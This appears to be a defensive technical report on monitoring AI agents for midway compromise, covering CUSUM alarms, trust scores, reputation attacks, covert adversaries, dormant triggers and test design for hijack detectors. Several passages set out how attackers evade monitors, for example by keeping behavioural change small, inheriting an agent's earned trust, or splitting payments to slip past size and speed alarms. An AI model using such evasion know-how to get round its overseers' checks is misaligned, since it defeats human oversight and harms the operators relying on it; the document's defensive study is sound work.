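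Pooling evidence from several agents can speed up detection when an attack affects all of them, but slow it down when only one is compromised. Suppose a poisoned tool affects ten invoice agents at once and raises each one's share of unusual actions to 3%. A single CUSUM over all their actions would still need about 440 actions, but ten agents produce that many in a quarter of a day. If only one of the ten is compromised, the pooled share rises from 1% to just 1.2%. Even a CUSUM set for that small rise would take nearly six days, compared with two for a separate alarm on that agent. An operator worried about both kinds of attack needs a pooled alarm as well as separate ones, and each adds false alarms.

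A monitor that repeatedly checks for change needs a sequential method rather than an ordinary significance test. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined monitors for automated judges, the language models that grade other models' output. One common practice is to compare a recent window of scores with the baseline at the 5% significance level after every observation. This raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

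In the same experiment, a carefully calibrated method related to CUSUM kept false alarms within the limit but missed a subtle real change. The paper's own method, which controls the error over the whole stream without calibration data, did better on both false alarms and detection.

### Language models strain the assumptions

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) already applies CUSUM to language-model agents, adding up how surprising their behaviour is on several separate measures. But these agents rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the delay formulas, and the false-alarm interval usually worsens first.

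Independence is a doubtful assumption because a language model's next action depends on what came before. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring for changes in how the model behaves given that history.

For the invoice agent, a bill from a new foreign supplier might cause two unusual actions in quick succession, one for the currency and one for the account. If all unusual actions came in pairs but still made up 1% of the total, a CUSUM set for 3% and an interval of 100,000 actions between false alarms would raise them more often than once every 10,000 actions. Treating each bill as one observation would remove most of this problem, but the verifier would then have 40 observations a day instead of 200.

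It is also hard to write down $f_0$ for free text. Many classical methods calculate the threshold from a known or simple distribution of normal data, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls impractical for the output of generative models. The paper instead uses past observations to bet on how the data may have shifted. Classifying actions as ordinary or unusual avoids this problem but discards everything else in the log.

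Thresholds set on one model may not work on a different model either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, using 18 drifting and 12 stable dialogues for each.

| Rule | Drifting dialogues flagged, Llama-3 70B | Drifting dialogues flagged, Gemma 3 12B | Stable dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
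| CUSUM on one measure | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 | Not given here |
| Fixed limit relative to a baseline, on another measure | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 |

The CUSUM had 33 turns to catch each drift. These samples are small, but they suggest that an operator should recalibrate the alarm whenever the supplier replaces the model, because the old false-alarm interval may no longer apply.

### What a long history adds

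A longer history gives a better estimate of normal behaviour. With 100 unusual actions in 10,000, the invoice agent's true rate could plausibly be between 0.8% and 1.2%. If it is 1.2%, a CUSUM set for a rise from 1% to 3% raises a false alarm about every 25,000 actions instead of every 100,000, and the company with 1,000 agents would get eight false alarms a day instead of two. With 100,000 actions on file, the plausible range narrows to between 0.94% and 1.06%. Even at 1.06%, a false alarm would occur only about every 63,000 actions.

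But a better estimate of normal behaviour doesn't remove the limit on detection speed. The table of delays already assumes that the verifier knows the exact honest rate, as it would from an infinitely long history. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) proves a lower limit on the delay that applies even when the normal distribution is known. The paper defines delay as the number of observations within which the change is detected with a chosen high probability.

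They also analyse a detector that has to learn the normal average from $m$ observations before the change. It needs more than some minimum number, $M$, which depends on the size of the change and the permitted error. Apart from a term that matters only in unusual settings, their guarantee on the delay is

$$\frac{mM}{m-M}.$$

The guarantee is $2M$ with twice the minimum history, $1.11M$ with ten times, and $1.01M$ with a hundred times. It never falls below $M$, however long the history. The result assumes independent observations whose spread has a known limit.

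A long period of service can slow detection. Huang and Veeravalli note that a CUSUM with a fixed threshold is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. To keep the total chance of a false alarm small, they let the threshold rise with the logarithm of time. The threshold rises by at least 4.6 between action 10,000 and action 1,000,000, which would add at least 350 actions to the delay in detecting a change to 3%.

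A clean record, however long, cannot rule out an impostor or a dormant trigger. Singh proves this for every finite assessment, provided the adversary can tell when certification happens and keeps its access afterwards. Only continued monitoring or limits on later actions can restrain such an adversary.

### How good conduct becomes credit

Some ways of using history do harm. Suppose the designer leaves out CUSUM's reset and just adds up the log-likelihood ratios. Xie and colleagues give the average score per honest action as $-D(f_0\|f_1)$, which is $-0.0092$ when the verifier is looking for a rise to 3%. After 10,000 honest actions, the total is about $-92$.

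An attacker who takes over at that point starts with the total at $-92$, and it has to climb to the threshold at 0.0132 per action. With the cautious threshold of 11.5, that takes about 7,900 actions, or 39 days, compared with 875 actions from Lorden's formula. With the threshold of 6.8, it takes about 7,500 actions instead of 440. Every ten honest actions before the takeover delay the alarm by about seven actions.

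The problem is even worse for a conspicuous attack. A total tuned to detect a rise to 20% would reach about $-1{,}810$ after 10,000 honest actions. The attacker could then continue for about 4,200 actions, or three weeks, before the total raised an alarm, whereas CUSUM would raise one after 21 actions. Trust scores that let good conduct accumulate without limit can have the same fault.

A long averaging window has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the verifier counts unusual actions in a window of recent actions and raises an alarm when the count is three standard deviations above normal. The table shows roughly how long the average count takes to reach that limit.

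| Rule | Rise to 20% | Rise to 3% | Rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 actions, alarm at 20 unusual ones | 53 | 500 | Average count never reaches the limit |
| Last 10,000 actions, alarm at 130 unusual ones | 160 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| CUSUM set for each change | 21 | 440 | 3,300 |

The comparison is only rough because the rules have different false-alarm intervals, and the shorter window raises more false alarms than the longer one. Still, the long window is slow because thousands of honest actions dilute the new ones, and the short window drops actions too soon to detect a small change. CUSUM avoids having to choose a window length because its reset discards old honest actions, while its score can keep evidence of a slow change as long as that evidence keeps building up.

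### Attackers who keep the change small

The calculations so far treat the attacker's behaviour as given. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an adversary who knows the false-alarm interval and chooses the size of the change accordingly. They call the adversary covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to the interval, rather than with its logarithm. The alarm is then of little use, because it takes about as long to respond to an attack as to go off by chance.

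Their model is Brownian motion, a continuous signal with random noise, whose average rate of change shifts from zero to $\mu$. The adversary stays covert if $\mu$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. If $\mu$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, the average delay is about $0.563\gamma$, even with an optimal CUSUM detector designed for that value of $\mu$. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) includes a worked example with the same ratio, in which the false-alarm interval is 1,000 observations and CUSUM takes an average of 563 observations to detect a shift in the mean from 1,000 to 1,001.

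The theory also limits the damage such an adversary can do. If damage is the size of the change multiplied by the delay, its maximum grows with $\sqrt{\gamma}$. A hundredfold increase in the false-alarm interval therefore allows about ten times as much damage, and halving the damage would require roughly four times as many false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to separate observations and find the same boundary between detectable and covert behaviour for two standard distributions.

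These results assume independent noise and a change that stays constant after it begins. They also assume that damage depends on how far the recorded behaviour moves, which is reasonable for an attacker who inflates payments but not for one who diverts them. A verifier that records only call names cannot distinguish a diverted payment from a normal one, so $D$ is zero and the square-root limit offers no protection, however large the payment.

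Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, study a case closer to a late takeover, in which a trusted source, such as a server that recommends routes to drivers, falls under an adversary's control at an unknown time. They derive the adversary's best trade-off between harming a victim and avoiding detection, and show that a generalised CUSUM is asymptotically optimal against such attacks. The victim in their model observes its own losses, which suggests monitoring the outcomes of the invoice agent's work as well as its actions, for instance by counting complaints from unpaid suppliers.

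### Harmless changes that resemble an attack

Behaviour can also change for innocent reasons. Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, distinguish a bad change, with distribution $f_B$, from a confusing one, with distribution $f_C$, which should not trigger an alarm. During a confusing change, an ordinary CUSUM that compares $f_B$ with $f_0$ moves by an average of

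$$D(f_C\|f_0) - D(f_C\|f_B)$$

per observation. If the harmless new behaviour is closer to the attack than to the old normal behaviour, this number is positive and the score climbs.

For the invoice agent with the 3% setting, the dividing line is about 1.8%. If year-end work raises the share of unusual actions to 2.5%, the verifier will raise an alarm after about 700 actions, although nobody has attacked the agent. The false-alarm interval of 100,000 does not apply here, because it assumes the agent's behaviour has not changed.

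Chen and colleagues propose two procedures that add a second CUSUM, which compares the bad change with the confusing one. They assume all three distributions are known and that only one change occurs. An attack during the year-end rush would break the second assumption, because the agent's behaviour would change twice.

The second CUSUM also works only if the verifier records something that differs between the harmless change and the attack. If both raise the share of unusual actions to 2.5%, a count of unusual actions cannot separate them. The verifier could also record the kind of unusual action. Year-end work might bring large amounts and old bills, while payment fraud would bring new bank accounts. A separate CUSUM on new accounts could then detect the fraud without raising an alarm during the year-end rush.

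## Deciding how much credit a good record earns

Many systems compute a trust score from an agent's past conduct and use it to decide how much the agent may do or how closely to watch it. Unlike CUSUM with its reset, most trust scores accumulate credit for good conduct, and an attacker who takes over the agent inherits that credit.

### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online markets. If an agent has $r$ good actions and $s$ bad ones on record, then

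$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

This score is the expected chance that the next action is good, assuming the agent has a fixed but unknown rate of good behaviour and every rate was equally likely at the start. A new agent scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good actions and one bad action scores 0.8.

Suppose an operator restricts any agent whose score is below 0.9. A new agent reaches 0.9 after eight good actions. An agent with 100 good actions falls below 0.9 after 11 bad ones in a row, but an agent with 10,000 falls below it only after 1,111. At 200 actions a day, the invoice agent could do harm with every action for five and a half days before the restriction applied.

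A real attacker would mix bad actions with good ones. If the attacker diverts every payment, only one of the five calls per bill is bad, and the other four still earn credit. The score then stays above 0.9 for about 10,000 actions, or 50 days, during which the agent diverts about 2,000 payments. If the attacker diverts every second payment, the score never falls below 0.9. Both results optimistically assume that the verifier recognises each diverted payment as bad.

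The mistake is to assume a fixed rate. That assumption suits an agent whose reliability is unknown but constant, but a takeover changes the rate.

Recent designs for AI agents have the same weakness. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system shared by several agents, which blocks an agent from writing or deleting entries if its trust is below 0.3. Trust starts at 1.0, and each new signal about the agent changes it by

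$$\frac{\delta}{1+0.01\,n},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the signal and $n$ is the number of signals so far. Flagged content has a $\delta$ of $-0.03$. If trust can't rise above 1.0, a new agent is blocked after 27 flagged items in a row, while an agent with 10,000 signals on record is blocked after about 2,650. The paper presents this resistance to rapid change as a source of stability, and it does protect a reliable agent from a few mistaken flags. It also protects whoever takes that agent over.

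### Forgetting old conduct

Jøsang and Ismail anticipated that behaviour might change. They added a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the old totals before each new action counts:

$$R_t = \lambda R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + s_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, and $s_t$ is the reverse. The score uses $R_t$ and $S_t$ in place of the plain counts. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an action from 100 actions ago has 37% of the weight of the latest one.

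The table applies several factors to an agent with 10,000 good actions and a limit of 0.9. The last column gives the highest share of bad actions that an attacker can spread evenly through the agent's work without the agent ever falling below the limit.

| Forgetting factor | Score after 10,000 good actions | Bad actions in a row to fall below 0.9 | Bad actions tolerated indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
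| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.9999 | 1,111 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 105 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 1 | None |

With a factor of 0.99, the system responds to a burst of bad actions after ten instead of 1,111, but the factor hardly helps against a patient attacker. If an agent misbehaves once in every 20 actions, its score settles near 0.94. At the invoice agent's pace, that allows ten bad actions a day indefinitely.

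Only the factor of 0.9 stops the patient attacker, but it also puts an honest agent below the limit for 16 actions after a single action is wrongly marked as bad. If the verifier marks all of the invoice agent's unusual actions as bad, about two a day, the agent spends roughly 15% of its time under restriction. With a factor of 0.99, scattered mistakes do little harm, but a faulty bank connection that makes ten calls fail in a row would still get an honest agent restricted.

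Forgetting also caps the score an honest agent can earn. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, 500 good actions and 10,000 both give a score of 0.990, so an impostor needs only two and a half days to match the invoice agent's score. Much of the credit the invoice agent loses was poor evidence about its present state, though the loss may look unfair.

Forgetting also reduces the weight of old bad conduct. An attacker whose score falls below 0.9 after ten bad actions is back above it after four good ones. An operator who uses forgetting should therefore keep a restriction in place until a person has found out what happened, even if the score has recovered.

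### Ways to gain credit without deserving it

*Robustness of Trust and Reputation Systems* (2012) names two conditions that a score must meet to be useful. It has to reflect past conduct faithfully, and future conduct has to resemble the past. Attackers can break either condition, and Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, classify their methods by the part of the system they target. Common methods include:

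- giving false ratings, often through accomplices or invented identities;
- abandoning a bad record and returning under a new name;
- treating most partners well while cheating a chosen few;
- earning credit on small transactions and spending it on a large fraud;
- acting quickly, before bad conduct shows up in the score.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a case that combines two of these. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for \$135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

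False ratings are very cheap in some of the new registries for AI agents. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for such registries, and its software has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the median agent needed one piece of feedback to move its score past 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on each of the two other blockchains studied. One bad rating could also sharply lower a well-rated agent's score. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an automated buyer that bases payment decisions directly on such a score may risk an arbitrarily large sum, because the reputation system doesn't limit the loss.

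A company that rates its own invoice agent doesn't depend on strangers' feedback, but it can still let trust earned on low-stakes actions justify high-stakes ones. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to higher-value transactions. Another remedy is to keep a separate score for each kind of work. If the invoice agent has handled 20 genuine bank changes, its score for that task alone is 21/22, or 0.95. Two bad changes would bring that score below 0.9, while it would take 1,111 to bring the combined score that low.

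Separate scores leave little evidence for rare tasks, so designers may borrow evidence from related ones. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this borrowing. Its attacker had a perfect record on one easy skill and no record on the skill it wanted to exploit. A single fabricated episode made the system send it the tasks it wanted. The system's regret, its loss compared with the best choice of agent, rose from 0 to 0.94. Adjusting the amount of borrowing to how closely the skills are related worked well with honest agents but made the attack worse.

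An attacker who takes over an established agent doesn't have to fake ratings or make honest sales, because the agent has already earned its credit, perhaps on large and difficult transactions.

### A ceiling on trust

A better measure of trust would allow for the chance that the agent is taken over. Let $h$ be the chance of a takeover before each action. Assume that every action is checked, and that an honest agent always passes while a compromised one passes with probability $q$. Let $u$ be the verifier's confidence, just before a check, that the agent is honest.

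1. The agent passes. By Bayes' rule, confidence rises to $u/\bigl(u+(1-u)q\bigr)$.
2. An attacker may take over before the next action, so confidence falls by a factor of $1-h$.

As the clean record grows, the rise and the fall come into balance. Confidence then stays the same from one action to the next, so

$$u = \frac{(1-h)\,u}{u+(1-u)\,q},$$

which gives

$$u = 1-\frac{h}{1-q}.$$

If this is negative, confidence tends to zero. The table uses $h = 0.0001$, or one takeover per 10,000 actions on average.

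| Chance that a compromised agent passes a check, $q$ | Average checks until it fails one | Confidence after an endless clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0 |

The beta score would approach 1 in all three cases.

Confidence gets close to its ceiling fairly soon. If it starts at 0.5, it comes within one percentage point of the ceiling after about 460 clean actions when $q$ is 0.99, and after about 4,700 when $q$ is 0.999. The invoice agent takes two days to reach the first count and 24 days to reach the second, and the rest of its record adds almost nothing to the verifier's confidence.

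A takeover rate of 0.0001 is pessimistic for this agent, since it means one takeover every 50 days. But the ceiling depends on the ratio of $h$ to $1-q$, so it remains even with rarer takeovers if the attackers are also harder to detect. With one takeover every ten years and an attacker who fails one check in 100,000, the ceiling is 0.86.

The average number of checks before a failure is a kind of detection delay, so the ceiling is roughly $1 - h \times \text{delay}$ as long as the product is small. With $h$ still at 0.0001, the ceiling is about 0.96 when CUSUM takes about 440 actions to detect a rise to 3% unusual actions, and about 0.7 when it takes 3,300 actions to detect a rise to 1.5%. Faster detection therefore raises the trust an agent can earn, but a longer record soon stops adding to it.

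An attacker can also do nothing suspicious for a while, which makes $q$ equal to 1. Passing a check is then no evidence that the agent is uncompromised, and confidence falls to $(1-h)^n$ after $n$ actions, or 37% after 10,000. Against such an attacker, an agent with a longer clean record deserves less trust than a new one, because there has been more time for a takeover.

The derivation assumes that $h$ and $q$ are constant and that the checks are independent. In practice, an attacker may attack when defences are weak, and an operator can only estimate $h$ from other companies' breaches, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for producing a number for a dashboard.

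### Economic models of a reputation that changes hands

Economists have studied the same problem in firms and governments. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), Mailath and Samuelson consider a market where competent firms can choose to make an effort and inept firms cannot. Customers see only noisy signs of effort. Occasionally a firm leaves, and new firms compete to inherit its reputation. Mailath and Samuelson find that inept firms may profit by buying a high reputation and running it down. A thief who steals a trusted agent's key can similarly exploit the agent's reputation, but without having to buy it.

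*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) applies the idea to governments. Households decide whether to produce goods. A trustworthy government always taxes them at a moderate rate, while an opportunistic one can confiscate everything. At the start of each period, a government of either type may secretly be replaced by one of the other type. So even after seeing good behaviour, households' confidence in their government can rise no higher than 1 minus the chance that a trustworthy government has just been replaced. This is the ceiling above with $q = 0$, the case in which one check exposes every bad agent.

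Phelan's model also shows when an opportunistic government betrays households' trust. After a confiscation, households trust the government very little and produce little, so there isn't much to take. The opportunistic government then chooses at random between good and bad behaviour, and each period of good behaviour raises trust. Once trust passes the level at which households produce regardless, it always confiscates.

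If types never change, a sufficiently patient opportunist instead imitates a trustworthy government forever, because one betrayal would permanently destroy its reputation. Even a tiny chance of hidden replacement removes this equilibrium, since households can come to trust the government again after a betrayal.

The attacker in the model is an opportunist who weighs future gains, which may not describe a thief whose stolen key could stop working tomorrow. Still, both would rather act when trust is high. If an operator relaxes the limits once a score passes some level, that is the natural time to attack.

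### Punishing bad actions more heavily

A trust score can also react faster if bad actions count for more than good ones. *DynaTrust*, which Li, Hu and colleagues designed for teams of cooperating agents, does this with a modified beta score:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \omega \ \text{ after a safe action}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \omega\,\Psi \ \text{ after an unsafe one}, \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

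The penalty factor $\Psi$ is much larger than 1, and $\omega$ is larger for critical tasks.

When the rule is applied to the plain beta score with $\Psi = 10$, an agent with 10,000 good actions falls below 0.9 after 112 bad ones in a row, compared with 1,111 without the penalty. With $\Psi = 100$, it takes 12. But if the verifier wrongly marks 1% of an honest agent's actions as bad, the agent's score settles at about 0.91 with the smaller penalty and 0.50 with the larger one. A heavy penalty therefore needs a verifier that rarely marks good actions as bad.

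DynaTrust reduces mistakes by screening each instruction that one agent sends another. A small language model passes the clearly harmless ones. A jury of other agents votes on the rest, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The outcome changes the sender's trust score, and the system replaces any agent whose score falls below 0.3.

The researchers tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write software, using four frameworks and five language models. Some of the coding agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared and then sent harmful instructions or code. The workload had about five ordinary programming tasks for each adversarial one. The researchers did not count an attack as blocked if the underlying model refused it by itself.

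DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each exchange separately. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary tasks. A stricter version that removed an agent after one failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of ordinary tasks and cut the share the team completed from 85% to 67%.

Part of DynaTrust's advantage came from tracking agents' past conduct. When the researchers switched off trust updates but kept the screening, the average share of blocked attacks fell to about 80%, and false flags rose to about 6.6%. A record of past conduct can therefore improve decisions when the same agent attacks repeatedly, because each doubtful instruction adds to earlier suspicion.

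DynaTrust removed the hostile agent at turn 69 of a 100-turn run whose workload included 20 attacks. The system also screened each instruction the agent sent and could block an attack without removing the sender, so removal at turn 69 doesn't mean the agent acted freely until then.

The experiment doesn't cover agents taken over late. Its hostile agents carried triggers from the start and attacked too often to build up a record like the invoice agent's 10,000 actions. With that record and $\Psi = 10$, the modified beta score would fall below 0.3 only after more than 2,300 bad actions in a row. A taken-over agent would also keep its vote on the jury, weighted by the trust it had earned while honest. The paper acknowledges that a group of hostile jurors could dominate the vote in their field.

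### Spending limits that rise with trust

Some proposals tie an agent's permissions to its record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests transaction value caps and mandatory oversight for agents with little trust, while those with a high reputation "operate with minimal intervention". It argues that this gives agents an economic reason to behave well, since a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings. That incentive works only on someone who expects to keep the agent, so it does not deter an attacker who expects to lose it within days.

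*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 and sets spending limits by score level. It is an individual's draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, which has not adopted it as a standard. Sharif's company offers software that implements the draft.

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait at the level below |
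|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | \$0 | \$0 | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | \$10 | \$50 | None |
| L2 | 40–59 | \$100 | \$500 | 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | \$1,000 | \$5,000 | 14 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | \$50,000 | \$200,000 | 30 days |

The score averages five components with equal weight: verified code, successful transactions, consistent behaviour, length of service and freedom from anomalies. Each successful payment adds half a point to a bonus of up to 30 points, and anomalies subtract from the bonus.

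The waiting times mean an impostor needs at least 51 days to reach L4, though Sharif accepts that a patient one could still get there. Someone who steals an agent already at L4 avoids the wait. The draft puts the worst-case loss from such a theft at \$200,000, one day's limit, which assumes that someone notices within a day. Over 14 days, the median stay of intruders in Mandiant's investigations, losses could reach \$2.8 million under the same limit.

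These levels can fit a job poorly. The invoice agent, for example, pays out \$20,000 a day, so L3 is too low and L4 allows ten times what it needs. Its average payment is \$500, and the draft treats a payment as abnormally large only if it exceeds five times the agent's average. A thief with the agent's key could therefore make 80 payments of \$2,500 to one new account in a day without setting off the alarm for size. Spread over working hours, the payments would also avoid the alarms for speed and timing. The new recipient would count as an anomaly, but only at the lowest severity.

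The rating for consistent behaviour might drop once the thief starts using the key, but this would have little effect on the agent's level. If the other four components are at 100 and the bonus is at its maximum, a consistency rating of zero gives $80 + 30 = 110$, which the formula caps at 100, so the agent stays at L4. Length of service and verified code would still count toward the score, although neither shows who is using the key.

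The ceiling on trust is a reason to avoid such steep rises. With $h = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.99$, the chance that the agent is compromised is 2% after about 460 clean actions, and more clean actions can lower it only to 1%. Moving from L3 to L4 multiplies the daily limit by 40, so the expected exposure, which is the limit multiplied by the chance of compromise, would rise about twentyfold. It is safer to set the limit by what the job requires, perhaps \$30,000 a day for the invoice agent, and to let a good record reduce routine paperwork instead.

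### When to reset trust

A change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or keys can make part of its record out of date. Sharif's draft recommends replacing agents' keys every 90 days but forbids resetting the score when this happens. Keeping the score is reasonable for routine replacement, because a reset would punish operators for good security, but it is dangerous if an attacker who has broken into the operator's account can register a new key and inherit the old score.

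The right reset depends on which part of the record the change makes doubtful. An operator could use rules like these:

| Change | What the old record still supports | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine new key, confirmed through a separate channel | The agent's whole record | Keep the score |
| Key possibly stolen | Conduct before the theft | Replace the key and discard credit earned since the earliest possible theft |
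| New model | Facts about suppliers and usual amounts | Start the conduct score again |
| Edited instructions | Tasks that the edit doesn't affect | Reduce credit according to the size of the edit |
| New or altered tool | Actions with the other tools | Start again for that tool |

Full resets would be burdensome if the operator makes frequent changes. Under Sharif's waiting times, an agent reset after every weekly edit to its instructions would never rise above L2, which has a limit of \$500 a day. The operator would soon exempt the agent or stop recording edits.

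A partial reset follows from the same reasoning as the ceiling. If a change has a chance $g$ of introducing a compromise, confidence is multiplied by $1-g$. If the operator puts that chance at 5% for a new model, confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.94. With $h$ and $q$ as before, it returns to 0.98 after about 165 clean actions, which is less than a day's work. This recovery would be misleading if the new model contained a dormant trigger.

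Automatic methods for judging the size of an edit are at an early stage. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) presents a method meant to detect changes in an agent's traits from updates to its skill files. The paper validated the method on one trait, a tendency to seek data, using 63 public skills from a single repository. It notes that an attacker could use the same method to write edits that escape detection.

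A reset should only take credit away. If it also erased penalties, someone could clear a bad record with a trivial edit, much as a dishonest trader returns under a new name. DynaTrust's replacement agents also call for caution. They discard the old agent's memory, which helps if that memory was poisoned, but a trigger in the underlying model would survive in the replacement.

Trust resets also require a visible change. Attestation would detect no change after a hostile email or a copied key, so the attacker starts with all the trust that the honest agent had earned.

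## Testing the check with agents compromised midway

The delays and trust ceilings calculated so far depend on assumptions about how agents and attackers behave. To learn how a particular verifier performs, an operator has to take over a test agent partway through its service and measure how long the verifier takes to raise an alarm. Most published tests instead measure how well a detector separates good runs from bad ones, which is an easier task and can hide the weakness completely.

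### Why separate good and bad agents mislead

A test in which no bad agent has an honest past can't show how long an attack would last if an agent were compromised midway. Suppose a tester runs 100 honest invoice agents and 100 that divert every payment from their first day. The verifier uses the plain beta score with a limit of 0.9 and recognises each diverted payment as bad. Every honest agent soon reaches the limit and no bad agent ever does, so the score separates the two groups perfectly. But if an agent were compromised after 10,000 good actions, the same attack would go on for about 50 days.

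Separate runs can also differ in ways unrelated to a takeover. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined this on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. A simple classifier that only weighed words reached an AUC of 99.9%. The generator had used a different template for each category of run, and the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. In the AgentDojo runs they used, five fixed attack strings occurred in 99.6% of compromised runs and in no benign run.

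Detectors that learn such clues fail on other collections. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift scored between 47% and 52% on AgentDojo, which is no better than chance. *DriftNet* (2026) reports an F1 of 98.3% on AgentDrift for a small detector that also locates the hijacked steps. Its code is unreleased, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the architecture. Their version had an AUC of 99.8% on AgentDrift and 48% on AgentDojo. The original might do better, but a high score on one collection is weak evidence that a detector recognises takeovers.

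A better test starts the honest and compromised runs from the same history. The runs that He, Wang and Zhang built with shared openings do this, but over only about five steps.

### A test procedure

For the invoice agent, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Run copies of the agent in a sandbox on old, verified bills, with the live agent's model, instructions, memory and tools. Record 10,000 honest actions from each copy.
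2. Let the verifier build its baseline and trust score from each record as it would in service, and fix the alarm threshold.
3. Pick a takeover point at random and save the agent's complete state there.
4. Start two copies from the saved state and give both the same new bills. Compromise one of them, for example with a hostile email, a false note in memory or an altered tool. Leave the name, keys and permissions of both unchanged.
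5. Let both copies run until an alarm or a fixed limit. A limit of 24,400 actions would match the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases.
6. Repeat with honest records of 100 and 1,000 actions, and with attacks that raise the share of unusual actions to 20%, 3% and 1.5%.
7. Add runs without an attacker in which the operator makes a legitimate change, such as a new model, a new tool or year-end work.

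The random takeover point stops anyone from tuning the verifier to a known date and spreads the attacks over busy and quiet periods. To test credential theft, the tester should use a copy of the agent's key on another computer and include the bank's log, because the agent's own log won't show the theft.

Varying the length of the honest record shows whether the verifier lets earlier honest actions offset later suspicious ones. Without CUSUM's reset, a running total set to detect a rise to 3%, with a threshold of 6.8, would need about 590 actions after the compromise to raise the alarm if the agent had 100 honest actions on record, 1,200 if it had 1,000, and 7,500 if it had 10,000. CUSUM would need about 440 in all three cases. A delay that grows with the length of the record suggests that an attacker benefits from the agent's earlier honest behaviour.

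*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* comes closest to this procedure. It injected faults into live agent runs at known steps and set its alarms using only healthy runs. The faults were malfunctions such as endless loops and corrupted data, not attacks, and the runs were short. Still, two of the results are relevant to designing a takeover test.

The benefit of accumulating evidence depends heavily on how long the run continues after the fault. With nine or more steps left, a monitor that accumulated evidence caught 40 percentage points more faults than one without memory, but with three or fewer steps left, its lead was only nine points. A test that stops soon after the takeover therefore can't show the full benefit of accumulating evidence.

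Detection also depends on how quickly the agent's goal changes. The monitors caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections that contained them. Every monitor that looked for surprising single steps missed slow goal drift, and a measure of the run's self-consistency detected it only weakly. Tests that include only abrupt takeovers will therefore overstate how well the check works.

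### Honest changes as controls

The runs with legitimate changes test whether the verifier detects takeovers or just flags any new behaviour. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor calibrated on one language model raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs when it was moved to another, and its AUC was 53%. After recalibration on the new model, its AUC was 89%.

New tools can also cause a detector to flag harmless runs. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of familiar tools from their detectors to imitate tools that had not appeared in training. A neural network that read the sequence of calls wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when every tool was familiar and 74% when none was. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this, and it is a simple precaution for anyone who trains a detector.

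The choice of honest runs also changes the share of alarms that are real. One detector had an AUC of 87.9%, but if 2% of runs contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That share rises to 11.7% if all the honest runs are plain and falls to 3.9% if they are all hard cases, meaning harmless runs that resemble attacks. A tester who leaves out hard cases such as the year-end rush and the supplier with a new bank will therefore overstate how useful the alarms are.

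### What to report

A single accuracy figure for whole runs is a poor measure of how well a verifier detects a takeover. Suppose each test run has 10,000 honest actions followed by one day (200 actions) under an attacker. A verifier that never raises an alarm classifies 98% of the actions correctly. An alarm that goes off at random about once every 1,000 actions flags almost every compromised run, so counting only flagged runs makes its detection look nearly perfect. That count also gives an alarm on the attacker's last action, after all the money has gone, the same credit as one on the first.

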